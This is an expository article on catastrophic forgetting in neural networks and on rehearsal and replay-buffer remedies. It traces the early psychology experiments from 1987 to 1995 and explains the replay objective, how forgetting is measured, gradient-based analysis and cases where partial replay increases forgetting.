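# Rehearsal and replay buffers as a remedy for forgetting in neural networks

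## Forgetting in neural networks and the idea of rehearsal

A neural network trained on one dataset and then another tends to lose much of what it learned from the first, often within a few passes through the new data. This is called catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference. The most direct remedy is rehearsal, or replay, in which the network also trains on some of the old data while it learns the new. The old samples usually come from a store called a replay buffer. Psychologists first tried the method in the late 1980s on networks with a few dozen units. Engineers now use it for image classifiers, reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error) and language models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens (word fragments).

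Forgetting makes it expensive to keep a network current. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that updating a large network on new data alone does not work, so companies tend to retrain from scratch on all the data at regular intervals.

### Why one body of data can displace another

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as an image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of units multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces the output. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction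 that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times.

Each answer a neural network learns depends on many weights, and each of those weights also affects many other answers. This sharing helps the network handle new inputs, but it also means that training on new data can change old answers. If the network trains only on new data, the loss measures error only on that data, so nothing in the procedure detects when old answers get worse.

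A network with two weights can show forgetting. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. In task A, the input (1, 1) should give 1. In task B, the input (1, 0) should give 1. Training on A raises both weights equally until each is 0.5, which gives the correct output. Training on B then raises w₁ from 0.5 to 1 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has risen to 1.5. The weights (1, 0) would solve both tasks exactly, and gradient descent that alternates between the two samples converges to them. Sequential training misses this solution because only A's sample can lower w₂, and that sample is absent while the network trains on B.

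The same holds for networks of realistic size. A network that forgets the first task when trained on two tasks in sequence can learn both when their samples alternate, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting, as van de Ven and colleagues stress. The severity of the forgetting was harder to predict. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated that it might be mild, because the many small weight changes made for a new task could mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks.

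### The addition experiment of 1989

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested that hope in 1989 and coined the term "catastrophic interference". They trained a small network on simple arithmetic, first on the "ones facts" (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) and then on the "twos facts" (the same sums with 2 in place of 1). Hetherington and Seidenberg rebuilt the network with the same settings, and their paper *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989) gives the most detailed contemporary account. The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Of the input units, 12 encoded the first digit, 12 the second and four the operation. Three neighbouring active units represented each digit, so 1 and 2 shared two active units. The inputs for 1+5 and 2+5 therefore shared five of their six active digit units, though the sums differ.

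McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on the ones until every output unit came within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes. They then switched to the twos. Hetherington and Seidenberg report that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after two. Murre gives the same figures in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks* (1992), and adds that the network had no trouble when its training samples came from the whole set of sums.

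Hetherington and Seidenberg's replication leaves little doubt about the effect. The two sets had shared the sums 1+2 and 2+1, so they kept 1+2 only in the ones and 2+1 only in the twos, leaving 16 problems in each set. Averaged over five runs, the number of ones facts the network got right dropped from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five passes. Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in models of recognition memory in 1990.

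It is less clear whether the experiment's result applies to networks in general. Hetherington and Seidenberg blamed the training schedule, which drops the ones entirely once the twos begin, and argued that this is little like how children learn. In *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2021), Ruiz-Garcia objects to the network itself, arguing that it memorised sums as patterns when it should have learned a procedure. He built a network with 16 adjustable parameters whose structure follows the steps of binary addition, column by column with carrying, and trained it for 2,000 steps on the ones and then 2,000 on the twos. The loss on the ones kept falling throughout the training on the twos.

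This counterexample is narrow. Ruiz-Garcia could build the form of the right algorithm into the network because we know how to add, but nobody knows a comparable algorithm for recognising dogs. Still, it shows that sequential training does harm only when the weight changes that fit the new data worsen the network's answers on the old data. If one rule covers both and the network finds it, training on the new data can even improve performance on the old.

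### The replay objective

Rehearsal changes the quantity that training minimises. Write θ for all the weights of the network, L_new for the average loss on the new data and L_old for the average loss on the replayed samples. The objective is then

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · L_old(θ)

where λ, a number of zero or more, sets how much the old samples count. Van de Ven and colleagues give the same sum as the usual form of replay, with the weighting optional.

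Many programs never compute the two terms separately. They train in batches, small groups of samples that together determine one weight update, and fill part of each batch from the buffer. If a share α of the batch is old, its expected loss is

(1 − α) · L_new + α · L_old = (1 − α) · [L_new + α/(1 − α) · L_old]

The expression in square brackets is the replay objective with λ = α/(1 − α), and the factor in front only rescales the step. Mixing old samples into the batch is therefore equivalent, on average, to adding a weighted loss. The share α is the replay fraction, so 25% replay corresponds to λ = 1/3 and 50% to λ = 1. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compares these two levels with no replay.

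With α = 0 the method reduces to plain sequential training. The opposite extreme is joint training, in which the network learns from all the data, old and new, in one shuffled pool. Experimenters commonly run both for reference, using sequential training to show how much a network forgets without rehearsal and joint training to show what it could have learned with all the data available at once. Keeping every old sample and drawing evenly from the growing pool is one way to seek the benefit of joint training, but the share of new data then shrinks with every stage. If the stages are of equal size, data from the tenth makes up only a tenth of each batch. A fixed replay fraction keeps the work per new sample constant.

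How much λ matters depends on whether the old and new data conflict. In the two-weight example, any positive λ leads to the same solution, because the weights (1, 0) bring both losses to zero; a small λ only slows convergence. With a single weight w, an old-task loss of w² and a new-task loss of (w − 1)², no value of w brings both losses to zero. The minimum of the combined loss lies at w = 1/(1 + λ), which is 1 without replay, 0.75 for λ = 1/3 and 0.5 for λ = 1. More replay therefore moves w closer to the old task's optimum and further from the new task's.

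This tension is called the stability-plasticity trade-off. Stability is the ability to keep old performance, plasticity is the ability to learn new data, and methods that improve stability often impair plasticity. Replay cannot remove the trade-off, but it can prevent forgetting that isn't forced by a conflict in the data, as in the two-weight example. L_old is computed from the samples in the buffer, so replay protects old abilities only to the extent that those samples represent them, a limit the formula doesn't show.

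The main alternatives to replay do not retrain the network on old data. One family of methods penalises changes to weights in proportion to their estimated importance for earlier tasks, as *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Another adds new parameters for each task or reserves a separate part of the network for it.

### Measuring what a network has lost

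Studies of image classifiers usually report two numbers. Suppose a network learns T tasks in sequence, and that after each one the experimenter tests it on all tasks so far. Average final accuracy is the mean accuracy over all T tasks at the end. Forgetting, as *Combining Statistical Features and Deep Encodings for Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Time Series Classification* (2026) defines it, is the best accuracy the network ever reached on a task before the last training stage, minus its final accuracy on that task, averaged over all tasks except the last. An invented run with three tasks shows the arithmetic:

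| Tested after training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95% | – | – |
| Task 2 | 72% | 95% | – |
| Task 3 | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Average final accuracy is (50 + 70 + 90)/3 = 70%. The network has lost 45 points on task 1 and 25 on task 2, so average forgetting is 35 points. Some papers report backward transfer, which *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) treats as forgetting with the sign reversed, so a positive value means later training improved performance on earlier tasks.

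Average accuracy and forgetting can each mislead when reported alone. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of two networks trained on two tasks. One ends with 0% accuracy on the first task and 100% on the second, and the other ends with 100% and 0%. Their average accuracy is the same, although one network forgot the first task completely and the other never learned the second. A forgetting score misses the second failure, because a network that never learned a task has nothing to forget. Measuring accuracy on each task directly after training on it reveals this failure.

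Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it records only whether the top answer is right. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) examined 31 cases in which a classifier's accuracy on a class of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, had fallen to zero. A margin computed from the network's output probabilities still varied across these cases, with the middle half of its values between 0.32 and 0.50. The correct class was narrowly behind a rival in some cases and much further behind in others. Hetherington and Seidenberg found something similar in 1989 using a different method. Their network relearned the ones facts faster than it learned the threes, an equally hard set it had never seen. A score near zero therefore does not prove that the weights have lost all trace of the old data.

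Language models need a different measure of forgetting, because their basic task is to predict the next token and many continuations may be acceptable. Their loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A rise from 3.0 to 3.3, in natural logarithms, means that this probability has typically fallen from about one in 20 to about one in 27. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* measures forgetting by how far the loss on held-out old text has risen above its earlier minimum. It also measures the two sides of the trade-off separately, using the average loss over all tasks at the end of training for stability and the average loss on each task right after training on it for plasticity.

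### The settings in which researchers study forgetting

The difficulty of avoiding forgetting depends heavily on what the network must do at test time. A common experiment splits MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into five pairs of digits and trains a network on one pair after another. In task-incremental learning, the network receives each test image along with its pair, such as 0 and 1, and only has to choose between those two digits. In domain-incremental learning, the question stays the same while the inputs change. For example, the network might have to classify each digit as even or odd without receiving its pair.

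In class-incremental learning, the most demanding setting, the network learns classes in groups over time and must then tell all of them apart, here all ten digits, without being told the group. Zeros and nines never occur in the same training stage, so sequential training never requires the network to separate them. Replay puts both into one batch. Penalties on weight changes don't, and van de Ven and colleagues report that such methods often struggle in this setting. This probably largely explains why replay is, according to *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, by far the most popular approach to class-incremental learning.

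Online learning adds the restriction that each sample in the stream arrives only once, so the network cannot make repeated passes over the current data. A buffer is then the only way to train on any sample again, even a recent one. Since the stream may have no end, researchers often test accuracy throughout training and average the results.

The corresponding setting for language models is continual pretraining, in which a model that has already learned next-token prediction from a large corpus continues the same training on a new one. For example, *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* trains models on 100 billion tokens of English, then 100 billion of French, then 100 billion of German. Continual pretraining generally involves far more data and weight updates than fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose, and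 the risk of forgetting grows with the number of updates.

Most of what researchers know about replay comes from smaller-scale experiments. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) notes that image classification remains the main testing ground, and that the scale and redundancy of pretraining data make robust experiments on language models difficult. Benchmarks for image classifiers commonly allow the network only a small buffer, whereas a laboratory that trains a language model can keep its old text on disk and is limited mainly by the computing time needed to train on it again.

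## The first rehearsal experiments, 1987 to 1995

Most of the researchers who first tried rehearsal were psychologists, and catastrophic forgetting troubled them because people do not forget this way. French (1999) reviews the first decade of this work in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* ("connectionist" is the psychologists' word for neural-network models) and contrasts the networks with a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood. Volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairs gradually, whereas a network that McCloskey and Cohen gave a similar task forgot them abruptly. A network meant as a model of human memory had to forget more gradually, preferably by using a method people also use, such as going over old material.

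### Recovering old associations by retraining on a few

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, studied how quickly a network could recover associations it had partly lost. The network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. They drew 100 different strings of ten binary digits, paired each with a random output string, and trained the network for 1,300 passes, until it had learned all 100 pairs perfectly. They then trained it for 400 passes on five new random pairs, without any of the old ones. Finally, they retrained it on some of the original pairs and tracked the error on all 100.

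When they retrained on 50 of the old pairs, the error on the other 50 at first fell almost as fast as the error on the retrained pairs. The same held when they retrained on only ten pairs and measured the other 90. The other pairs improved because all the old pairs depended on the same weights. Learning the five new pairs had shifted those weights, and retraining on any old pair pushed them back towards their former values. The pairs were random, so no shared rule could explain the improvement.

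Hinton and Plaut gave a geometric reason for this, using a network with two weights and one output. Each association requires w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = y, which describes a straight line in the plane of possible weights. Two associations give two lines, and the trained weights are at the point where they cross. If later learning moves the weights some distance from this point in a random direction, they land somewhere on a circle around it. A little retraining on the first association then moves them straight towards the first line.

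The starting point determines whether that step also helps the second association. Unless the two lines cross at right angles, they cut the circle into two long arcs and two short ones. A step towards the first line also leads closer to the second if it starts on a long arc, but leads away from it if it starts on a short arc. The long arcs cover more of the circle, so retraining on one association is more likely than not to improve the other. This holds for a circle of any radius, so the effect does not require the damage to be small.

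They also calculated the size of the effect for a network without hidden units whose inputs are zeros and ones. Let n_a and n_b be the numbers of input units that are active in associations A and B, and n_ab the number active in both. A little retraining on A then improves B, on average, by the following fraction of what the same retraining on B itself would achieve:

n_ab² / (n_a · n_b)

The overlap n_ab enters twice because it determines how many of B's weights the retraining on A adjusts and also makes the two errors likely to have the same sign, since damage to a shared weight pushes both outputs in the same direction. If each input unit is active with probability one half, a quarter of the units are active in both associations, and the fraction is 1/4.

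Training one association improves each of the others by a quarter as much as it improves itself, and these contributions add up. Retraining 50 of 100 associations improves each of the other 50 by 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units. Each retrained association gains one unit from its own training and 49 × 0.25 from the other retrained ones, or 13.25 in total. The associations left out therefore improve 94% as much as the retrained ones, a figure that agreed well with Hinton and Plaut's simulations of such networks. With ten retrained associations, the improvements are 2.5 and 3.25 units, a ratio of 77%.

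This calculation treats the later learning as random noise in the weights. The simulation with the larger network suggests that learning five real associations is close enough to random noise for the effect to appear. The calculation also covers only the start of retraining. Further training on the first association removes the part of the damage that affects that association and leaves the rest. In the picture of the plane, the circle of possible positions flattens into an ellipse stretched along the first line, and less of its edge lies on the arcs from which both associations gain. Retraining on a few old items therefore quickly restores much of the rest, but the gain for these other items soon diminishes.

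The "fast weights" of the title had a separate purpose, which was to restore old associations temporarily. Each connection carried two weights, and the network used their sum. The slow weight changed gradually and held long-term knowledge. The fast weight changed more readily but lost 1% of its value after every update, so it faded once training errors became small. During retraining, the fast weights cancelled the recent changes in the slow weights, so the old associations came back. The new ones returned when the fast weights decayed.

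Hinton and Plaut compared this with a photographer who refocuses a blurred picture by working out a correction from one known image and applying it to all the others. They noted that the transfer between associations works equally well with ordinary weights. Fast weights only make the recovery temporary, so it does not permanently damage the new associations. The network could therefore switch between old and new knowledge rather than keep both available. French doubts that the arrangement could cope with a long sequence of new patterns, and Murre observes that an experiment on retraining does not directly address the problem McCloskey and Cohen raised.

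### Overlapping lessons in arithmetic

Two years later, Hetherington and Seidenberg found equally fast recovery in the addition network. After 40 passes through the ones facts and 40 through the twos, it answered only 12.5% of the ones correctly. They then retrained it on a mixture of ones and threes. Three passes raised its score on the ones to 86.3%, and five raised it to 97.5%.

They saw the same pattern in a model that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable words. Twenty training trials on "pint" increased its error on "tint", which looks similar but has a different vowel sound. Two trials on "tint" then brought that error below what it had been before the "pint" training.

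If a few reminders can repair the damage, reminders during the new training might prevent it. Hetherington and Seidenberg pointed out that schools already teach arithmetic this way, since practice sheets mix new sums with sums from earlier lessons. They phased new sets of sums in and old ones out over five stages of ten passes each. Every set contained 13 sums that appeared in no other set. The table shows how many copies of each set were in one pass.

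| Stage | Ones | Twos | Threes | Fours | Fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 5 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Performance on the ones dipped slightly when the twos were added and recovered within a few passes. Later additions caused similar dips, though the stage 4 dip was noticeably smaller. In stage 5, without any further training on the ones, the network still averaged less than one error on the 13 sums. Hetherington and Seidenberg continued training on the stage 5 mixture until the network had gone 35 passes, or 2,730 trials on other sums, without training on the ones. It still got an average of 11.8 of the 13 right over five runs. Under the strict schedule, it had forgotten most of them within five passes through the twos.

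In Hetherington and Seidenberg's training schedule, sets from earlier stages made up two thirds of the training in stage 2, three quarters in stage 3 and five sixths in stages 4 and 5. These fractions are high by later standards, and the researchers did not test how far they could lower them.

The material may partly explain why the ones survived after their removal from training, when rehearsal in the narrow sense had stopped. All the sets follow the rule of addition, and neighbouring digits share input units, so practice on the twos and threes probably helped to maintain the ones. A 1993 study by McRae and Hetherington, cited in French's review, supports this reading. They first trained networks on a random sample from a highly regular domain, after which new items from that domain no longer caused catastrophic interference, a benefit that lists of unrelated items do not provide.

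### Ratcliff's rehearsal buffer

In recognition-memory experiments, people study a list of usually unrelated items one at a time, then pick out the studied items from a mixture of old and new. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested whether multilayer networks could reproduce these results. His networks were encoders, which learn to reproduce each input pattern at the output through a layer of hidden units. When he trained them on one item after another, they quickly forgot well-learned items as new ones came in.

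Ratcliff tried several remedies, including a rehearsal buffer. Anthony Robins repeated that experiment in *Catastrophic Forgetting, Rehearsal and Pseudorehearsal* (1995), and this description follows his account. The network trained on each new item together with the three most recently learned ones. When it had learned all four, the oldest left the buffer and the next new item entered. Ratcliff found that this did little to prevent forgetting.

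This happens because each item stays in training only while the next three arrive. If 20 items follow it, the network learns the last 17 without rehearsing it. L_old covers only three items at any moment, so the weights can move in any direction that suits those three and the new one, whatever the effect on earlier items. Choosing the three most recent items makes this worse, because later learning has had the least time to damage them, while the oldest items, which need rehearsal most, are left out.

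Ratcliff also tested other variants, including a network with prior knowledge and one that received information about context, but none solved the problem. McCloskey and Cohen had earlier failed to solve it with changes that did not involve rehearsal. The encyclopedia article *Catastrophic interference* lists overtraining on the first list, freezing some weights and changing the target values among the measures that failed to reduce the interference satisfactorily.

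French is more favorable, writing that all the rehearsal schemes of the period, including Ratcliff's, made catastrophic forgetting less severe. The two verdicts are compatible because Ratcliff wanted a network that forgot as people do, and somewhat slower catastrophic forgetting falls short of that.

The second problem Ratcliff found was that networks lost the ability to tell studied items from new ones. In an encoder, a pattern counts as studied if the output closely matches the input, and as new if they differ. This test works while the network reproduces only the patterns it has trained on. After enough training on enough patterns, however, it may learn to copy any input to the output, so new patterns also count as studied. He found that discrimination either fell as learning went on or rose and fell irregularly.

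French called this outcome "catastrophic remembering", the name Noel and Amanda Sharkey gave it in 1995, and knew of no immediate solution for such models. Rehearsal is unlikely to provide one, because a network that rehearses more patterns is more likely to become a general copier. Rehearsal could therefore reduce forgetting but make the network worse at distinguishing patterns it was trained on from new ones. Classifiers do not face the problem in this form, because their task is to assign an input to a category, not to detect whether it appeared in training.

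### Recent reminders and random reminders

Murre's experiments of 1992 showed that how well rehearsal works depends heavily on which old items are rehearsed. His network had eight inputs, five hidden units and eight outputs, and it learned to reproduce ten random patterns of eight numbers. He counted a pattern as learned when the cosine of the angle between the pattern and the output exceeded 0.99, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. He ran each condition 100 times, with new patterns and starting weights each time.

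The cosine is a lenient measure here because all the numbers in the patterns are positive. Any two patterns therefore point in roughly similar directions, and an untrained network already scores 0.863 on average. When Murre trained the network on the patterns strictly one at a time, it ended up scoring below that baseline. Training on the first five patterns together and then the last five together caused less interference, though still a considerable amount.

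Murre then adapted the overlapping stages of Hetherington and Seidenberg. A window moved along the list, so that the network trained on each new pattern together with the most recent ones. He tried four window sizes. The larger the window, the less the network forgot, but even the largest was hardly better than training in two separate blocks.

In the last experiment, Murre drew the old patterns at random from everything the network had learned so far. The network forgot far less when it rehearsed three or four of these patterns with each new one, and Murre called the remaining interference only slight. The total number of rehearsals was no greater than with the moving window.

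The two schemes distribute the same number of rehearsals differently. The table gives the expected number for patterns at several positions in a list of ten, assuming that each new pattern is trained with three old ones, or with all the old ones when there are fewer than three.

| Position in the list | Three most recent | Three at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | 6.0 |
| 4th | 3 | 3.0 |
| 7th | 3 | 1.1 |
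| 9th | 1 | 0.3 |
| All ten together | 24 | 24 |

Random choice favours the early patterns, which have to survive the most later training. It also spreads the rehearsals over time. The fourth pattern gets three rehearsals under either scheme, but with the moving window they all come while the network learns the fifth, sixth and seventh patterns, and it gets none during the last three. With random choice, the rehearsals can come at any point up to the end of the list. Murre's experiment changed the number and the timing of the rehearsals together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

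Unlike rehearsal, adding hidden units did not reduce forgetting. When Murre repeated the strictly sequential training with 20 hidden units instead of five, recall got slightly worse if anything. Hetherington and Seidenberg had also found similar results with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units. Murre attributed this to overlap in the hidden layer. About half of the hidden units respond to any given pattern, so two patterns nearly always share several of them, and an overlap of only two active units can be enough to erase the earlier pattern almost completely. Adding units increases the number they share. Murre argued that reminders let the network find hidden representations that stay distinct across the whole list, not just within the group it is currently learning.

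Murre offered random rehearsal as a rough model of the articulatory loop, the silent repetition by which people hold a list in mind. He conceded that the model was only partial, since the procedure assumes that every old item is still fully available. People can rehearse only what they still remember, but Murre's program read the old patterns from a perfect record outside the network, and every replay buffer that stores real samples depends on such a record.

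### Many items briefly or three items fully

Robins compared different rehearsal schemes in 1995. His network had 32 inputs, 16 hidden units and 32 outputs. It learned 20 base items together and then 10 more one at a time, while he measured how well it could still reproduce the base items. In each scheme, the network trained on three old items alongside each new one. He averaged the results over 50 replications.

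Recency rehearsal, Ratcliff's procedure, again gave little protection. From the fourth added item onwards, the three most recent items are all additions, so the network no longer trains on any base items. By then, at most six of the 20 base items can have been rehearsed.

Random rehearsal replaced the three most recent items with three drawn from everything learned before, and the network trained on the resulting group of four until it had mastered the new item. This worked better, as it had for Murre, but the coverage was still patchy. If each draw gives every earlier item the same chance, the probability that a base item is never chosen during the ten additions is

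17/20 × 18/21 × 19/22 × … × 26/29 ≈ 0.27

About five of the 20 base items would therefore get no rehearsal at all.

Sweep rehearsal also used three random old items at a time, but Robins drew a new set of three for every pass. The new item stayed in every pass until the network had learned it. No old item received enough consecutive training to be fully relearned, but nearly all received some. Sweep rehearsal was the most effective of the three schemes by a clear margin and kept the disruption of the base items small.

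The amount of rehearsal does not explain the difference between random and sweep rehearsal. If the network needs 100 passes to learn the first added item, both methods present old items 300 times. Random rehearsal presents three base items 100 times each and the other 17 not at all, while sweep rehearsal presents each of the 20 about 15 times.

Repeatedly presenting the same few items becomes less useful over time. The size of a weight change depends on the remaining error, so once the network reproduces the three chosen items well, showing them again changes almost nothing. Meanwhile, training on the new item keeps changing the weights, without any correction from the other 17 items. Under sweep rehearsal, an item that the network has begun to forget will soon be drawn again, and its error then produces a correction. Hinton and Plaut also found that retraining on one item helps the others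 most at the start and progressively less as it continues, so brief training on many items makes better use of this transfer than long training on three.

Robins described the network as approximating a function that the training items fix at certain points. A curve held firmly at three points can still bend everywhere else, while a curve held loosely at 20 points keeps its general shape, though it may no longer pass exactly through each one.

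Robins remarked that sweep rehearsal was only slightly faster than retraining the network from scratch on all the items. It also saved no storage, because the program had to keep every item to be able to draw from all of them. Both findings come from a collection of 30 items, and the savings could well be different when a few new samples are added to millions of old ones. In the same paper, Robins addressed the need for storage with a version of rehearsal that uses items generated by the network itself.

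### What "earliest remedy" can mean

Whether rehearsal was the earliest remedy for catastrophic forgetting depends on what counts as a remedy. Hinton and Plaut used the word "rehearsing" in 1987, two years before McCloskey and Cohen named the problem, and credited Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski with describing the transfer effect in 1986. But Hinton and Plaut's procedure repaired old associations after the new learning had finished, whereas rehearsal today means mixing old items into the new training.

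In 1989, Hetherington and Seidenberg successfully mixed old items with new ones during training. They presented this as a more realistic training schedule and as evidence that McCloskey and Cohen had exaggerated the problem of forgetting. Their schedule was fixed, with no buffer and no rule for choosing old items.

Ratcliff's 1990 paper describes the earliest explicit rehearsal buffer among these experiments and reports that it failed. Publication dates do not fully establish the order of the experiments, because Hetherington and Seidenberg had already cited an unpublished 1989 manuscript by Ratcliff. Researchers also proposed remedies other than rehearsal. In 1990, Chris Kortge proposed a learning rule that concentrated weight changes on the novel parts of a pattern, and in 1991 French published a method that reduced the number of strongly active hidden units so that patterns overlapped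 less.

Rehearsal buffers did not protect unrelated items well until Murre's random rehearsal in 1992 and Robins's sweep rehearsal in 1995. Both methods kept Ratcliff's basic idea of training each new item alongside a few old ones. They got better results by changing which old items the network saw and, in Robins's case, how often it switched between them. Long-Ji Lin's 1992 experience replay belongs to the separate history of reinforcement learning.

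## Why training on old samples protects old performance

Hinton and Plaut used geometry to explain why retraining on one old association tends to repair the others. A gradient calculation shows how replay can prevent forgetting in the first place, but it holds only for one small training step. Over a whole training run, replaying too few samples can make forgetting worse.

### The effect of a single training step

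The gradient of a loss lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight. Let g_new and g_old be the gradients of L_new and L_old at the current weights. Gradient descent on the new data alone subtracts η·g_new from the weights, where η, the step size, is a small positive number. If the step is so small that the old loss behaves like a straight slope, that loss changes by

ΔL_old ≈ −η · (g_old · g_new)

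The expression in brackets is an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the gradients are less than 90° apart and learning the new data also lowers the old loss, while a negative value means that learning the new data raises the old loss, which is forgetting. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, use these signs to define transfer and interference between any two samples.

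With replay, the step follows g_new + λ·g_old, and the change becomes

ΔL_old ≈ −η · (g_old · g_new + λ · |g_old|²)

Here |g_old|² is the sum of the squared entries of g_old. It cannot be negative, so the added term can only lower the old loss. When the two gradients conflict, replay exactly cancels the harm at

λ* = −(g_old · g_new) / |g_old|²

Suppose g_new is (3, 1) and g_old is (−1, 1). Their inner product is −2 and |g_old|² is 2, so λ* is 1. The combined gradient is (2, 2), which is at right angles to g_old, so it leaves the old loss unchanged. Any larger λ lowers the old loss.

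Replay protects old performance but slows learning on the new data. The new loss falls by η·(|g_new|² + λ·g_old·g_new), which is 8η in the example, compared with 10η without replay. At λ*, learning on the new data stops only if the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

*Understanding the Forgetting of (Replay-Based) Continual Learning via Feature Learning* (Wan et al., 2025) presents a theoretical model in which forgetting is harmless if the angle between two tasks' signals is acute or slightly obtuse, but harmful at larger obtuse angles. In this model, replay widens the range of angles at which forgetting is harmless.

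### Why old performance can drop before it recovers

The first-order formula has a gap at the moment when new training begins. A network that has just finished learning the old data is near a minimum of L_old, so g_old is close to zero, and the formula predicts almost no forgetting. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives an exact expression for what it leaves out. If the weights move by Δ, then

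ΔL_old = g_old · Δ + ½ · Δᵀ H Δ

where H is the curvature of the old loss, averaged along the straight line between the two sets of weights with more emphasis on the early part. At a minimum the first term vanishes and all the forgetting comes from curvature. Replay has no effect at that point either, because λ·g_old is zero too. It starts to push back only after the new data have moved the weights and the old error has begun to rise.

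In the two-weight example from the introduction, training on task B alone raised the output for A from the correct 1 to 1.5. With λ = 1 and very small steps, the output for A still rises to about 1.14 before returning to 1.

Full-sized networks behave similarly. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, trained an image classifier on five tasks and replayed all the data from earlier tasks at every stage. Accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task began, and then recovered. Better sample selection or a larger buffer cannot remove this "stability gap", because the experiment already used the true L_old. Experimenters had mostly overlooked it because they usually test a network only after it finishes training on each task. The gap matters most for a system that people rely on while it is still learning.

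### What replay changes at the end of training

Replay also moves the minimum that training approaches, and this effect lasts. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a model whose output distribution mixes an old component, with weight β, and a new one. Supervised fine-tuning on new data alone has its unique optimum at β = 0, even though the model could represent the old component perfectly. If old samples make up a share α of the training data, the optimum moves to β = α. Mixing the old component into the model's side of the loss instead leaves the optimum at β = 0.

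This argument does not require the old samples to appear in the same batches as the new ones. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Deng et al., 2025) compares mixed batches with sequential rehearsal, in which the network revisits old tasks one after another. In the paper's theoretical analysis, sequential rehearsal does better when the tasks are dissimilar. In experiments with deep networks, a hybrid that mixed similar tasks and revisited dissimilar ones separately did better than standard mixing.

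### A small example in which partial replay does harm

The calculations so far use the gradient of the whole old loss, whereas a buffer supplies the gradient for only the stored samples. A linear model with three weights shows what can go wrong. Its weights start at (1, 0, 0). The old items are a = (1, 0, 0) with target 1 and c = (0, 1, 0) with target 0, and the model answers both correctly. The new item is b = (1, 1, 1) with target 0, but the model initially outputs 1.

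Gradient descent changes the weights of a linear model only along the inputs in the training data. So if some set of weights fits those data exactly, training ends at the set closest to the starting weights. For each choice of replayed items, the table gives the result, which is the same for any λ above zero.

| Replayed | Final weights | Squared error on a | Squared error on c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
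| Nothing | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | 1/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| a | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| c | (1/2, 0, −1/2) | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| a and c | (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replaying either old item alone raises the total error on the old items by an eighth. Replaying both reduces that total to zero, so the three items do not conflict.

To answer b correctly, the model must lower the sum of its weights by 1. Without replay, each weight falls by 1/3. If replay holds the first weight in place, the other two must each fall by 1/2, so the squared error on c grows from 1/9 to 1/4. Only the third weight can change without affecting an old answer, and training changes it alone only when replay protects the other two.

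This effect cannot be seen in the single-step formula. The gradients for a and c are always at right angles, so correcting a never disturbs c directly, but it does so indirectly through b. Restoring the first weight makes the answer to b wrong again, and the next step on b pushes the second weight down further. Each replay step on its own lowers the total old loss, but that loss is higher by the end of the run.

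The harm in this example depends on squaring the errors. Replaying one item reduces the sum of the absolute errors from 2/3 to 1/2, but it concentrates the error on a single item, and squaring penalises that concentration.

### Proofs that replay can increase forgetting

*Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves that much larger increases are possible. It builds on a model of forgetting in linear regression from *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022). The assumptions look favourable to replay, since the data contain no noise and one set of weights fits every sample of every task. Each task alone leaves some directions of the weights undetermined. Training starts from zero weights and continues on each task until the error is zero, which again leads to the nearest solution.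 Forgetting is the squared error at the end of training, averaged over the earlier tasks.

A worst-case theorem shows that for any number of tasks T ≥ 2 and any number of weights ≥ 3, there are a sequence of tasks and a single stored sample for which forgetting shrinks in proportion to 1/T without replay but stays above a fixed level with replay. All samples have length 1, so the result does not depend on an unusually large one.

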